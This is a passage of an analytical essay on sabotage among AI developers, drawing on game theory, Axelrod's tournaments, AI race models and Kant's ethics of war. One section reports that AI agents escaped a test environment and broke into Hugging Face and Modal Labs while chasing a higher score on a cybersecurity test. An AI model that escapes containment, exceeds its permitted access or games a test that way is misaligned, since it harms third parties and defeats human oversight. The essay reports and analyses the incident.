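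Evidence from sport partly fits the model. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that sabotage was more common in horse races where handicaps had made the horses more evenly matched. Judo players used penalised defensive moves more often against higher-ranked opponents, as the model would suggest, but lower-ranked players also used them more than higher-ranked ones. In the model, the leader and the laggard have the same incentive to sabotage, so it doesn't explain this difference. One explanation in the survey is that stronger contestants get more from their own effort and so need sabotage less.

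### What the experiments found

People hide sabotage, so most of the evidence comes from sport and the laboratory. Spanish football teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls, after a win became worth three points instead of two. When judo's rules changed in 2009 to allow one foul without a penalty, competitors committed more of them. Both results, which appear in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, are in the direction the theory predicts, although fouls are only a rough measure of sabotage.

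For *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran a laboratory experiment in which 336 students played 30 rounds in groups of four, each with one employer and three workers. The employer set the total pay and how much more the best worker would get than the other two. The workers then chose how much effort to make and, in most versions, how much sabotage to commit, on a scale from 0 to 50. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money, and each unit of sabotage reduced the output of both other workers.

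| Average sabotage | Same pay for all | Extra pay for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral wording** | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| **Workplace wording, with the word "sabotage"** | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| **Neutral wording, with group chat** | 1.4 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose by 0.041 units for each unit of prize gap, about half the 0.083 that the theory predicted. The students also paid to harm one another when everyone received the same pay, although the theory predicted no sabotage in that case. Self-interest explains why sabotage increased with the prize gap, but not why it increased less than predicted or why it occurred when pay was equal.

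Calling the act sabotage made the clearest difference when there was no prize to win. With a prize at stake, the fall from 11.0 to 9.9 was small enough to be chance. The new wording also described the players as an employer and employees, so the word "sabotage" may not explain the whole effect. This is modest support for the hope that developers will behave better once everyone calls such acts sabotage.

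Chat helped more, partly because groups used it to agree on equal pay. But its effect on sabotage disappeared in the last round, which was the closest the experiment came to a single contest. The experiment can't show how often a company would risk prosecution for a large contract, because its participants were students playing for about 20 euros. It also doesn't test Konrad's argument about bystanders, since each act of sabotage hit both rivals.

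### How much trust restraint requires

The contest model assumes that one developer's loss is mostly the other's gain. If competition could lead to a disaster that harms both, they may face a trust dilemma instead. How much each side must trust the other then depends on four payoffs:

- *R*, when both show restraint
- *T*, when it alone breaks the rule
- *P*, when both break it
- *S*, when it alone shows restraint

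Let *q* be the probability that the rival will show restraint. Restraint gains *R* − *T* if the rival shows it too and loses *P* − *S* if not, so it is at least as good when *q*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(*P* − *S*). The threshold, which was one half in the earlier trust dilemma, is therefore in general

*q* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, a developer must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The formula's numerator is what the developer loses by being the only one to hold back, so the larger that loss, the more confident it must be. The formula applies only when *R* is larger than *T*, so it doesn't cover a prisoner's dilemma.

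*The Manhattan Trap* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, and argues that the race would then be extremely dangerous. A rival state would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

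The paper gives illustrative payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses these last two figures, which doesn't fit the paper's argument.) With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections might provide that much confidence.

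In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it should race. Holding back would be safer only if it were 90% confident in China's restraint. So whether imperfect inspections are good enough depends heavily on how bad each side thinks the outcomes are.

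### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues make this dependence explicit by giving a safe victory a value of 1 and measuring the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on the same scale. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty in the paper's charts.

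| Perceived harm, *C* | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is in the bottom range, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle range, they face a trust dilemma, and the trust required falls quickly as *C* rises. A state needs to be about 79% confident in its rival if *C* is 2, but only about 20% confident if *C* is 5. If the loser of a safe race still received 30% of the winner's payoff, the boundaries of the middle range would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

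A clear lead creates a different problem. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both states paused, then when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard should race. The paper calls this "Subversion", although the laggard only takes more risk to catch up and does nothing to the leader's project.

These results come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The model also assumes that both states agree on the size of the harm, which may be the hardest thing for them to agree on.

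### From racing to sabotage

Neither paper is about sabotage between companies. A shared danger from racing can even make sabotage more attractive, because a developer that fears its rival's project has more reason to want it to fail. *The Manhattan Trap* treats attacks on AI projects as something a race would provoke. An agreement not to race would remove much of the motive for such attacks, but the paper's argument does not show that states would leave each other's projects alone without one.

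Konrad's argument implies that having more competitors discourages sabotage against any one rival, but Roussel and colleagues expect that it would also make a pause harder to sustain.

The trust dilemma carries over more directly if sabotage endangers the saboteur too. Corrupting a rival's training data might make its model dangerous, and an accident could hurt the whole industry. In the two-developer contest, suppose any sabotage creates a 1% chance of an accident in which each developer loses 2,000, an expected loss of 20 each. A lone saboteur now gets about 43 instead of 63, which is less than the 50 it gets from mutual restraint. If a second act of sabotage adds no further danger, the contest becomes a trust dilemma, and each developer needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will refrain for restraint to be its better choice. If the second act adds as much danger as the first,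 restraint is best whatever the rival does.

A developer that thinks the danger is small or the prize decisive is still in a prisoner's dilemma. If it put the chance of the accident at 0.5%, it would calculate an expected loss of 10, less than the 13 it gains from sabotage. If the prize were doubled, a lone saboteur would gain about 47 from four units of sabotage, far more than the expected loss of 20.

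*The Manhattan Trap* has a good reply for states, that a decisive prize is unlikely to come with a small danger. The reply is weaker for companies, because they can make a great deal of money without gaining military dominance and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. A company may also believe its own safeguards are better than its rival's, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude.

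One developer that thinks the danger is negligible is enough to undermine restraint. If A thinks this and B knows it, B has little reason to expect A to refrain from sabotage. B's best reply is then to sabotage A too, even if B takes the danger seriously and would have refrained against a rival that also took it seriously.

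## Can reciprocity keep rivals honest without an enforcer?

AI developers usually compete against the same rivals repeatedly. The leading companies release new models every few months, buy one another's services and hire from the same pool of people. Sabotage that would benefit a developer in a single contest may therefore do it more harm than good once the victim can respond. Fear of that response can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, without any court or regulator.

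### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when egoists would cooperate without a central authority. Thomas Hobbes had answered in the seventeenth century that they would not. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes how he invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. In each round, a program chose to cooperate or defect, and could base its choice on both players' earlier moves. It scored 3 points (*R*) if both cooperated, 1 (*P*) if both defected, 5 (*T*) for defecting against a cooperator and 0 (*S*) for cooperating with a defector.

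The simplest of the 14 entries won. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Tit for tat won again, although every entrant knew how well it had done. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it earned good scores against many opponents. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave opponents that resumed cooperating, and was easy to understand.

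*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit for tat, since many entrants had designed cooperative programs after seeing the results of the first tournament. In a field of 272 that included the original programs, Borufsen's ranked highest of them, at 16th. Most of the top places went to strategies trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents.

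Teams can also beat reciprocity. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) reports that a group of programs designed to work together won a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries. A developer that deals fairly with each rival separately could still lose to several rivals acting together.

The tournaments show that restraint doesn't depend on goodwill. Axelrod found a similar pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often disobeyed their commanders and avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. This could last because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Axelrod also warned that cooperation between rivals can be bad for everyone else, as when two companies keep prices high.

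### How much the future must count

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Whether it deters sabotage depends on how much future rounds matter to the players. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight of the next round relative to the present one, so that at *δ* = 0.9 a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. According to Axelrod, *δ* is below 1 because people care less about later rewards and because the relationship may end.

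A developer that always shows restraint gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it sabotages its rival, it gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, so the next round must count at least half as much as this one. At *δ* = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and sabotage 14.

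Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A developer that expects sabotage in every round, no matter what it does, should still respond with sabotage. As Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, repetition thus brings the prisoner's dilemma closer to a trust dilemma.

The formula also assumes that the victim always finds out. Suppose instead that it discovers each act of sabotage with probability *d* and otherwise carries on as before. The saboteur gains *T* − *R* now and risks losing *R* − *P* in every later round, so restraint is at least as good when

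*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *δ*) / (*δ*(*R* − *P*)).

The table gives the result for Axelrod's payoffs. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to keep sabotaging until the victim catches it.

| Weight of the next round, *δ* | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

A modest risk of discovery can therefore deter a developer that cares about the future. At *δ* = 0.9, it would gain 2 points from sabotage and lose the equivalent of 18 if the victim found out. Hobbes used the risk of discovery in his reply to the Fool, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. But the chance of discovering some kinds of sabotage may be too low to deter them. If customers had only a 2% chance of discovering silent degradation, *δ* would have to be at least 0.98 to deter it. The payoffs also come from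 a tournament, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI companies.

### Does the race have a last round?

If two players know which round will be their last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Both will then defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate. Axelrod kept the length of the games in his second tournament secret, which prevented programs from planning around a known end.

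The contest between AI developers has no agreed end date, but it would effectively end if one developer gained a lead so large that the others could no longer retaliate. Axelrod's game excludes this possibility because no player can eliminate another. Askell and her colleagues thought that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played only once. They also called a definite endpoint speculative and suggested that companies might keep racing to stay ahead.

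Since then, the companies' behaviour has looked more like a race without an end. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. But deterrence depends on what developers expect, and some people at these companies expect a sharp break. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. An OpenAI employee compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

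Even a vague expectation that the contest will end weakens restraint. Suppose a developer values the next round at 95% of the present one if the contest continues, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will. Multiplying the two gives a discount factor of *δ* = 0.855, and a 17% chance of discovery is enough to deter sabotage. If the developer comes to think the chance of another round is only 60%, deterrence requires a 75% chance of discovery, and if it thinks the chance is 50%, even certain discovery is not enough.

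The temptation to sabotage also grows as the prize gets closer. If sabotage in one decisive round were worth 21 points instead of 5, *δ* would have to be at least 0.9 even if sabotage were certain to be discovered. A rival that expects the decisive round soon has a reason to strike first, even if it doesn't expect to win the race.

However, a company with an unbeatable lead might still fear prosecutors, customers and its own staff, even if it no longer feared its rivals. It could ignore future consequences altogether only if it expected that none of these groups could hurt it either. A state that expected a decisive military advantage would have fewer such worries.

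### Identifying the saboteur

Axelrod assumes that players recognise each other and remember what happened between them. A developer whose training run has failed may not know whether anyone sabotaged it, let alone who. So *d* is the chance of noticing the sabotage multiplied by the chance of tracing it to the right rival. If a victim notices half of all attacks and correctly traces a fifth of those, *d* is 10%, just short of the 11% needed at *δ* = 0.9.

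Some acts are easier to trace than others. A company that copies a model through false accounts has to query it repeatedly, which leaves a long trail of requests, while someone who corrupts a dataset once leaves far less evidence. If the victim has four rivals and doesn't know which is responsible, retaliating against all of them punishes at least three innocent companies, but not responding fails to deter further attacks. The culprit may also be a criminal group or a foreign state.

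Mistaken retaliation weakens deterrence as well as being unfair, because a developer has less reason to behave well if it may be punished anyway. Let *f* be the chance that a round without any sabotage still sets off permanent retaliation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the condition for restraint becomes

*d* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/*δ* + 2*f*.

At *δ* = 0.9, a 5% chance of mistaken retaliation raises the chance of discovery needed to deter sabotage from 11% to 21%. A victim could catch more saboteurs by demanding less proof, but this would strengthen deterrence only if the chance of discovery rose by more than twice as much as the chance of mistaken retaliation.

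### When an accident looks like an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two companies. The victims were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the break-ins, but a company that found a competitor's software in its systems could easily have mistaken it for a deliberate attack.

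OpenAI disclosed the break-ins on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced the company to pause its model training, and that it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The disclosure gave the victims an explanation other than sabotage, but that alone proves little, since a developer that had ordered a break-in could also blame its agents. The pause is more convincing, because a company that attacks a rival to get ahead will not want to lose time. Even so, OpenAI had good reason to pause whatever other companies thought, as it had just lost control of its agents. Independent evaluators could help to settle whether a break-in was sabotage.

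The developer is also partly to blame for this kind of accident. The victim suffers the same intrusion whether the developer was malicious or careless, and if carelessness had no consequences, saboteurs would claim to have been careless. A victim could reasonably demand compensation and better safeguards without attacking in return.

Strict retaliation works badly when accidents happen. If two developers each have a 1% chance per round of an accident that looks like an attack, permanent retaliation will end their cooperation after about 50 rounds on average. Tit for tat does better at first, but a single accident starts a feud. If developer A's agents hit developer B by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, and in the round after that A retaliates while B cooperates. They keep taking turns hitting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.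 Another accident may end the feud or turn it into constant mutual sabotage. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round, however rare the accidents are.

Researchers responded by designing more forgiving strategies. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists Generous Tit For Tat and Pavlov among those that cope better with errors. Generous Tit For Tat forgives some defections. If it forgives one in three, an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes. With Axelrod's payoffs, it can't safely forgive much more often, because a patient rival could then do better by defecting every other round than by cooperating. Pavlov repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Two Pavlov players return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

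Knight and colleagues tested the original tournament programs with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. His program behaves much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also checks its opponent's record and starts defecting if the opponent appears to move at random or defect most of the time.

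But being gentler was not enough to win the noisy tournament. The winner cooperated in only 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average. The test was also unfair to the original entrants, who might have written different programs if they had expected errors. Knight and his colleagues recommend generosity when errors are common, but also reciprocating defection. A developer might therefore let one suspicious incident pass but keep a record of it, and respond firmly to a pattern.

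Developers can also talk to one another, unlike the tournament programs. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts worry that an honest mistake in one team's safety work could set off long retaliation, and they propose studying apology and forgiveness as ways to prevent it.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and her colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They wrote about whether companies would invest enough in safety while racing one another, but the same factors apply to a rule against sabotage.

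| Factor | What it means | How it might apply to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | A record of openly admitting mistakes |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is valuable | Rivals can safely use one another's services |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it alone cooperates | Backups and good security limit the damage |
| Low advantage | A company gains little if it alone defects | A smaller gap between winning and losing |
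| Shared downside | Mutual defection is costly | Sabotage could cause accidents that hurt everyone |

Four of the factors correspond to the game's payoffs. A higher *R* or *S* favours cooperation, and so does a lower *T* or *P*. The permanent-retaliation condition leaves out *S*, but *S* still affects how much companies must trust each other to show restraint. Better security raises *S* by limiting what a trusting company can lose, and lowers *T* by limiting what a saboteur can gain. A company can improve its security without anyone else's agreement.

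Making mutual sabotage more destructive, which lowers *P*, is a riskier way to encourage restraint. It strengthens the threat of retaliation but also increases the damage from every mistaken retaliation.

Some of these factors can be present without the others. Axios describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said that pacing it was probably in everyone's interest. The signatories saw a large shared downside, but thought that competition prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone, because the first to do so would be highly exposed. Refraining from sabotage should be easier than slowing down, because a company can leave its rivals alone and still develop its own models as fast as it likes.

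Askell and her colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies cooperation by treating it as a deliberate yes-or-no choice that everyone understands. In practice, a company may break a rule without meaning to, or two companies may disagree about what the rule requires. The researchers also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

### Why retaliation may come too late in a race

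Axelrod's players collect points in every round, but a developer may care mainly about one large prize at the end. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have modelled this kind of race several times, beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019). Two teams must complete a set number of development steps, and in each round each team either follows safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them costs nothing and makes a team *s* times as fast, but it also risks a disaster that would wipe out the winner's gains. Teams tend to copy the strategies of more successful teams.

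When the prize is large and skipping precautions makes a team *s* times as fast, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team will beat a safe one to the prize, so safe conduct spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between them, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, yet most end up unsafe.

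Tit for tat does not solve this problem. A team that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival falls behind if the rival starts out unsafe, and switching to unsafe play afterward does not remove the rival's lead. Sabotage could create a similar problem if the first strike set the victim back so far that retaliation could not change who won.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow down a rival that has skipped precautions, but slow themselves down too. Punishment reduced unsafe conduct at the levels of risk where it was a problem, even when the punishment was fairly inefficient. When the risk of disaster was low, however, punishment that slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppressed fast development that would have benefited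 everyone. A team deciding whether to punish would need to know how great the risk was, which is hard to tell early in a technology's development.

The punishments in these models could be as mild as reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but they can also include sabotage, since the *AI Bidding War* agenda lists cyberattacks on unsafe teams as an example. The 2020 paper acknowledges that rivals might slow one another down for bad reasons, such as getting ahead, but it models only safe teams punishing unsafe ones. Its results are therefore not evidence that developers in general would behave better if they were free to sabotage one another. In one of its calculations, a punisher stops both itself and its rival from ever finishing the race. This prevents unsafe development, but few companies would choose to stop their own progress to achieve it.

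In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races while varying which teams competed with each other. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct was much less common than when all teams were equally connected. This suggests that persuading a few influential developers might be enough to change how the others behave. But the simulations used at least 100 teams, far more than there are companies at the frontier of AI.

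All these models reduce development to two choices, assume that teams can see what their rivals did, and use invented values for prizes and costs. A disaster in these models wipes out the unsafe winner's gains, whereas a real one could also hurt rivals and the public. The models can show how a mechanism might work, but they can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a different arrangement. Teams could promise one another to be safe and were punished only for breaking that promise, so teams that made no promise could take risks freely. This protected useful innovation when the risk was low and reduced unsafe conduct when the risk was higher. But if punishment was inefficient, some teams made the promise and then broke it.

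A promise not to sabotage rivals would work somewhat differently. The model lets teams opt out because taking risks is sometimes good for everyone, but there is no similar reason to let a company corrupt its rivals' data just because it never promised not to. A promise would mainly make clear in advance what counts as a breach and what a developer must do if its agents break into another company by accident. The other developers would still have to detect a breach before they could punish it.

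## What did Kant think rivals owe one another before they share a law?

A developer that was sure nobody would trace its sabotage would have no retaliation to fear, so it would need another reason for restraint. The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that rivals owe one another some restraint even in the middle of a war, with no court above them.

Kant explained why in two late works. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is a short essay laid out like a treaty, with articles that states would have to accept before they could live in peace. The *Doctrine of Right* (1797), called *The Philosophy of Law* or the *Science of Right* in older English editions, is his main work on law. Both are about right, which for Kant concerns what people may force one another to do, whatever their motives. He held that each person has one innate right, to be free from constraint by someone else's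 choice, as far as everyone else can have the same freedom. In a rightful condition, public law settles what that freedom allows, so that each party doesn't have to rely on its own judgment. Kant had individuals and states in mind, not companies.

### Two wrongs in a lawless condition

If a farmer living where there are no courts declares that a field is his, he tells everyone else to keep off it. According to §8 of Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, which the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2011) quotes in a commentary on Kant, he thereby also accepts a duty to keep off what belongs to them.

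In §42 Kant argues that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person gives him equal assurance of restraint. He needn't wait until he has been robbed, because he can see in himself how much people like to dominate others. People who intend to remain without law do one another no wrong by fighting, since each claims the same licence. But Kant adds that they do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to remain in a condition where nobody is safe from violence.

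Kant explains in a footnote how both can be true. If besiegers agree to terms for a garrison's surrender, then break them and mistreat the soldiers as they march out, they can't complain if their enemy later plays the same trick on them. But both sides have then helped to make agreements worthless, which harms everyone who might need one. Kant repeats the point more bitterly in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Two peoples who feud by force or deceit get what they deserve if they destroy each other, but they still show no respect for the idea of right.

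On this view, a tit-for-tat player who copies a defection does the original defector no wrong. But two players who are content to retaliate forever share in the larger wrong of remaining without a common law, whatever they score.

In §44, Kant argues that people have reason to leave the state of nature even if nobody has behaved badly, because each person does what seems right to him and there is no competent judge when two of them disagree. He describes this condition as lacking justice, which is different from being full of injustice. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) identifies three defects in it. Nobody can put others under a new obligation just by deciding to, nobody has any assurance that others will keep to the rules, and nobody has the authority to say how a rule applies in a disputed case. A legislature, an executive and courts, respectively, remedy these defects. The two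 farmers could not do so by being more honest, because neither has the standing to make law for the other.

The first duty that people in a lawless condition owe each other is therefore to enter a rightful one. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasise that Kant calls this duty a postulate of practical reason, which makes it a starting point for deciding what to do, not a prediction about how people will behave. People may also enforce it. A neighbour who stays outside the law threatens me just by living next to me, so I may demand that he join me under a common law or move away.

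Kant argues that before people share a law, they have a right to their possessions, but only a provisional one. If they had no right at all, they would have no duties about one another's possessions, and so no obligation to create a law that would secure them.

States are in a similar position, but Kant did not want a single government over them all. He proposed a federation that states would join freely and whose only aim would be to prevent war. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez (2025) point out in *Kant's Spies* that even this federation would only hold back hostility, which would be in constant danger of breaking out again. States may therefore spend a very long time without a secure law between them, and Kant needed to say what they may do to one another in the meantime.

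### Why enemies must be able to trust each other later

The sixth preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids states at war to commit hostile acts that would make mutual trust impossible once there is peace. Kant's examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy's country. He calls them dishonourable stratagems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

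1. States at war have no court above them, so neither can pass judgment on the other as a criminal or fight a war to punish it.
2. Unless one side is to destroy the other, the war has to end in an agreement.
3. Neither side will make an agreement without some trust in how the other thinks, because it has to believe that the other will keep its word.
4. Dishonourable stratagems destroy that trust. They also outlast the war, since states that have begun to use them go on using them in peacetime.
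5. They therefore lead to a war of extermination, which could destroy both sides and every right they were fighting over.
6. Such a war is absolutely forbidden, and so are the means that lead to it.

The fourth step is the weakest. It is a claim about how people behave, and Kant says the result is inevitable, but European states had used spies and assassins for centuries and still made peace. If Kant means only that these acts make peace harder to reach, his claim is much more plausible, but it supports a strong presumption against them rather than an absolute ban. A state could then ask whether one poisoning might shorten a war enough to be worth the damage to trust.

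Kant thought his sixth article binds at once and in all circumstances. So does the first, which says that a treaty with a secret reservation for a future war is only a ceasefire. He thought some of the others, such as the one on gradually abolishing standing armies, could wait for suitable circumstances.

In §57 of the *Doctrine of Right* he reaches a similar ban by another route. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote the passage, which is about a state that is defending itself. It may use any means except those that would make its subjects unfit to be citizens. The forbidden means include using its own subjects as spies, using anyone as an assassin or poisoner, and spreading false reports. We can set the argument out like this:

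1. A state has equal rights among other states only if it is fit to take part in a lawful order with them.
2. It is fit to do so only if its people are fit to be citizens, who live under common laws and can rely on one another.
3. A state that orders its subjects to act treacherously makes them unfit for this.
4. It therefore makes itself unfit for equal rights among states, even if it was the victim of the war.

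The sixth article is mostly about how treachery affects a future peace with the enemy, while §57 also covers its effect on the side that uses it. Neither makes an exception for a just cause. On Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez's reading, even a citizen's volunteering to spy would not make it permissible, for the same reason that nobody can validly agree to become a slave. The claim that a spy can no longer be a citizen is hard to believe of everyone who has spied. It is more convincing when applied to organisations, because a government that trains people to lie and sabotage may find it hard to rely on their reports.

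Kant's list is stricter than the modern law of war. Both forbid abusing a surrender, but §57 also forbids spreading false reports, which that law permits as a ruse.

### What the publicity test can and cannot show

The two bans deal with particular acts, but near the end of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant offers a general test for any action that affects other people's rights. Such an action is unjust if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity.

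To apply the test, we imagine announcing the maxim to everybody and ask whether the plan could still succeed. If the announcement would make the plan fail by turning everyone against it, Kant infers that they would resist because the plan threatens all of them with injustice. A policy that nobody has published can still pass, as long as publishing it would not make it fail in this way.

One of Kant's examples is a ruler who promises another state help or territory but intends to break his word whenever his own state's welfare is at stake. If he said so openly, other states would avoid him or unite against him, so his maxim is unjust. Another example is a large state that wants to take over a small one lying between two parts of its territory. If it announced this, small states would form alliances early or other great powers would compete for the small state.

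Kant's test applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail of carrying it out, so it need not condemn the innocent secrets that companies and governments keep. A company bidding for a contract hides its price because its bid would fail if it published the figure. But it can openly say that it keeps its prices secret until the bids are opened, and its rivals do the same. There is still room for argument about how general a principle to test.

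Kant says explicitly that passing the publicity test does not show that a maxim is just, since whoever has decisive superiority has no need to hide what he intends. A state that nobody can resist can announce that it will seize its neighbour's harbour and then do it.

Kant's example of rebellion shows how much this test favours the powerful. He accepts that a people whose rights a tyrant has violated does the tyrant no wrong by dethroning him. But he thinks rebellion is still unjust, because a people founding a state could not openly reserve a right to revolt without claiming power over its ruler. The ruler can openly say that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, because he expects to win. Kant was content with this result, but many readers will see it as a reason to use the test cautiously when one side is much stronger.

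Kant also proposed a positive version, under which maxims that need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez explain that it is meant to remove distrust, because a policy that works only when everybody knows about it gives nobody reason to suspect a hidden one. Kant left the details for another occasion.

### May a state attack a rival because it has grown?

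Kant's use of the test is most relevant to sabotage when a neighbour has become alarmingly powerful but has done nothing wrong. He asks whether weaker states may attack it together, on the assumption that it will oppress them because it can. He answers that they may not, because announcing this policy would bring on the danger they fear. The stronger state would strike first, and an alliance of small states would be little use against a power that knew how to divide them.

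Two years later Kant seems to say the opposite. In §56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, he gives a state a right of prevention when another is actively preparing armaments. Using that right could be ordinary self-defence against an attack already under way. But in the translation that Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote, he also includes the "menacing increase in another state's power" by acquiring territory. He says that this wrongs the weaker state before the stronger one has done anything to it, and that in the state of nature the weaker state may legitimately attack.

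Interpreters have tried to reconcile these passages. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez report that Brian Orend finds in Kant a right of self-defence that includes a right of anticipatory attack. Any rational agent could accept a principle of resisting aggression, so acting on it would not violate Kant's moral law. This reading fits the words about armaments well but the words about growth less well, because a state can grow without preparing to attack anyone.

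Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez accept that §56 is more favourable to prevention than the earlier essay, and they too derive the right from self-defence. They then ask how a state could know when to use it, whether a perception of risk is enough, and at what point building up an army wrongs the neighbours. They answer that a threatened state should first find out what its rival intends, by spying if the rival will not explain itself. This narrows the right of prevention considerably, but the two texts still conflict.

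Section 42 suggests another way to reconcile them. When Kant says that an attack is legitimate in the state of nature, he may mean only that it does no wrong to the state attacked, since neither side has given the other any assurance. The publicity test concerns whether everybody could accept the attacker's policy. An attack could then be unjust to the world at large without wronging its victim, as with the broken surrender. The weakness of this reading is that Kant does not draw the distinction in §56. He also says there that the growth itself is a wrong, which is strange because the state may only have bought some land.

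If this reading is right, the permission belongs to a condition that both states have a duty to leave. A state that relied on it could not also claim to be working towards a lawful order. Either way, Kant was suspicious of people who used such arguments. His list of the tricks of false politics includes inventing evil aims for other states, or treating the likelihood that they will become dominant as legal grounds for undermining them while they are still peaceful.

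### Spies who make agreements possible

Kant's complete ban on spying now looks like the weakest part of his position. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that the ban conflicts with his own theory and rests on mistaken factual claims.

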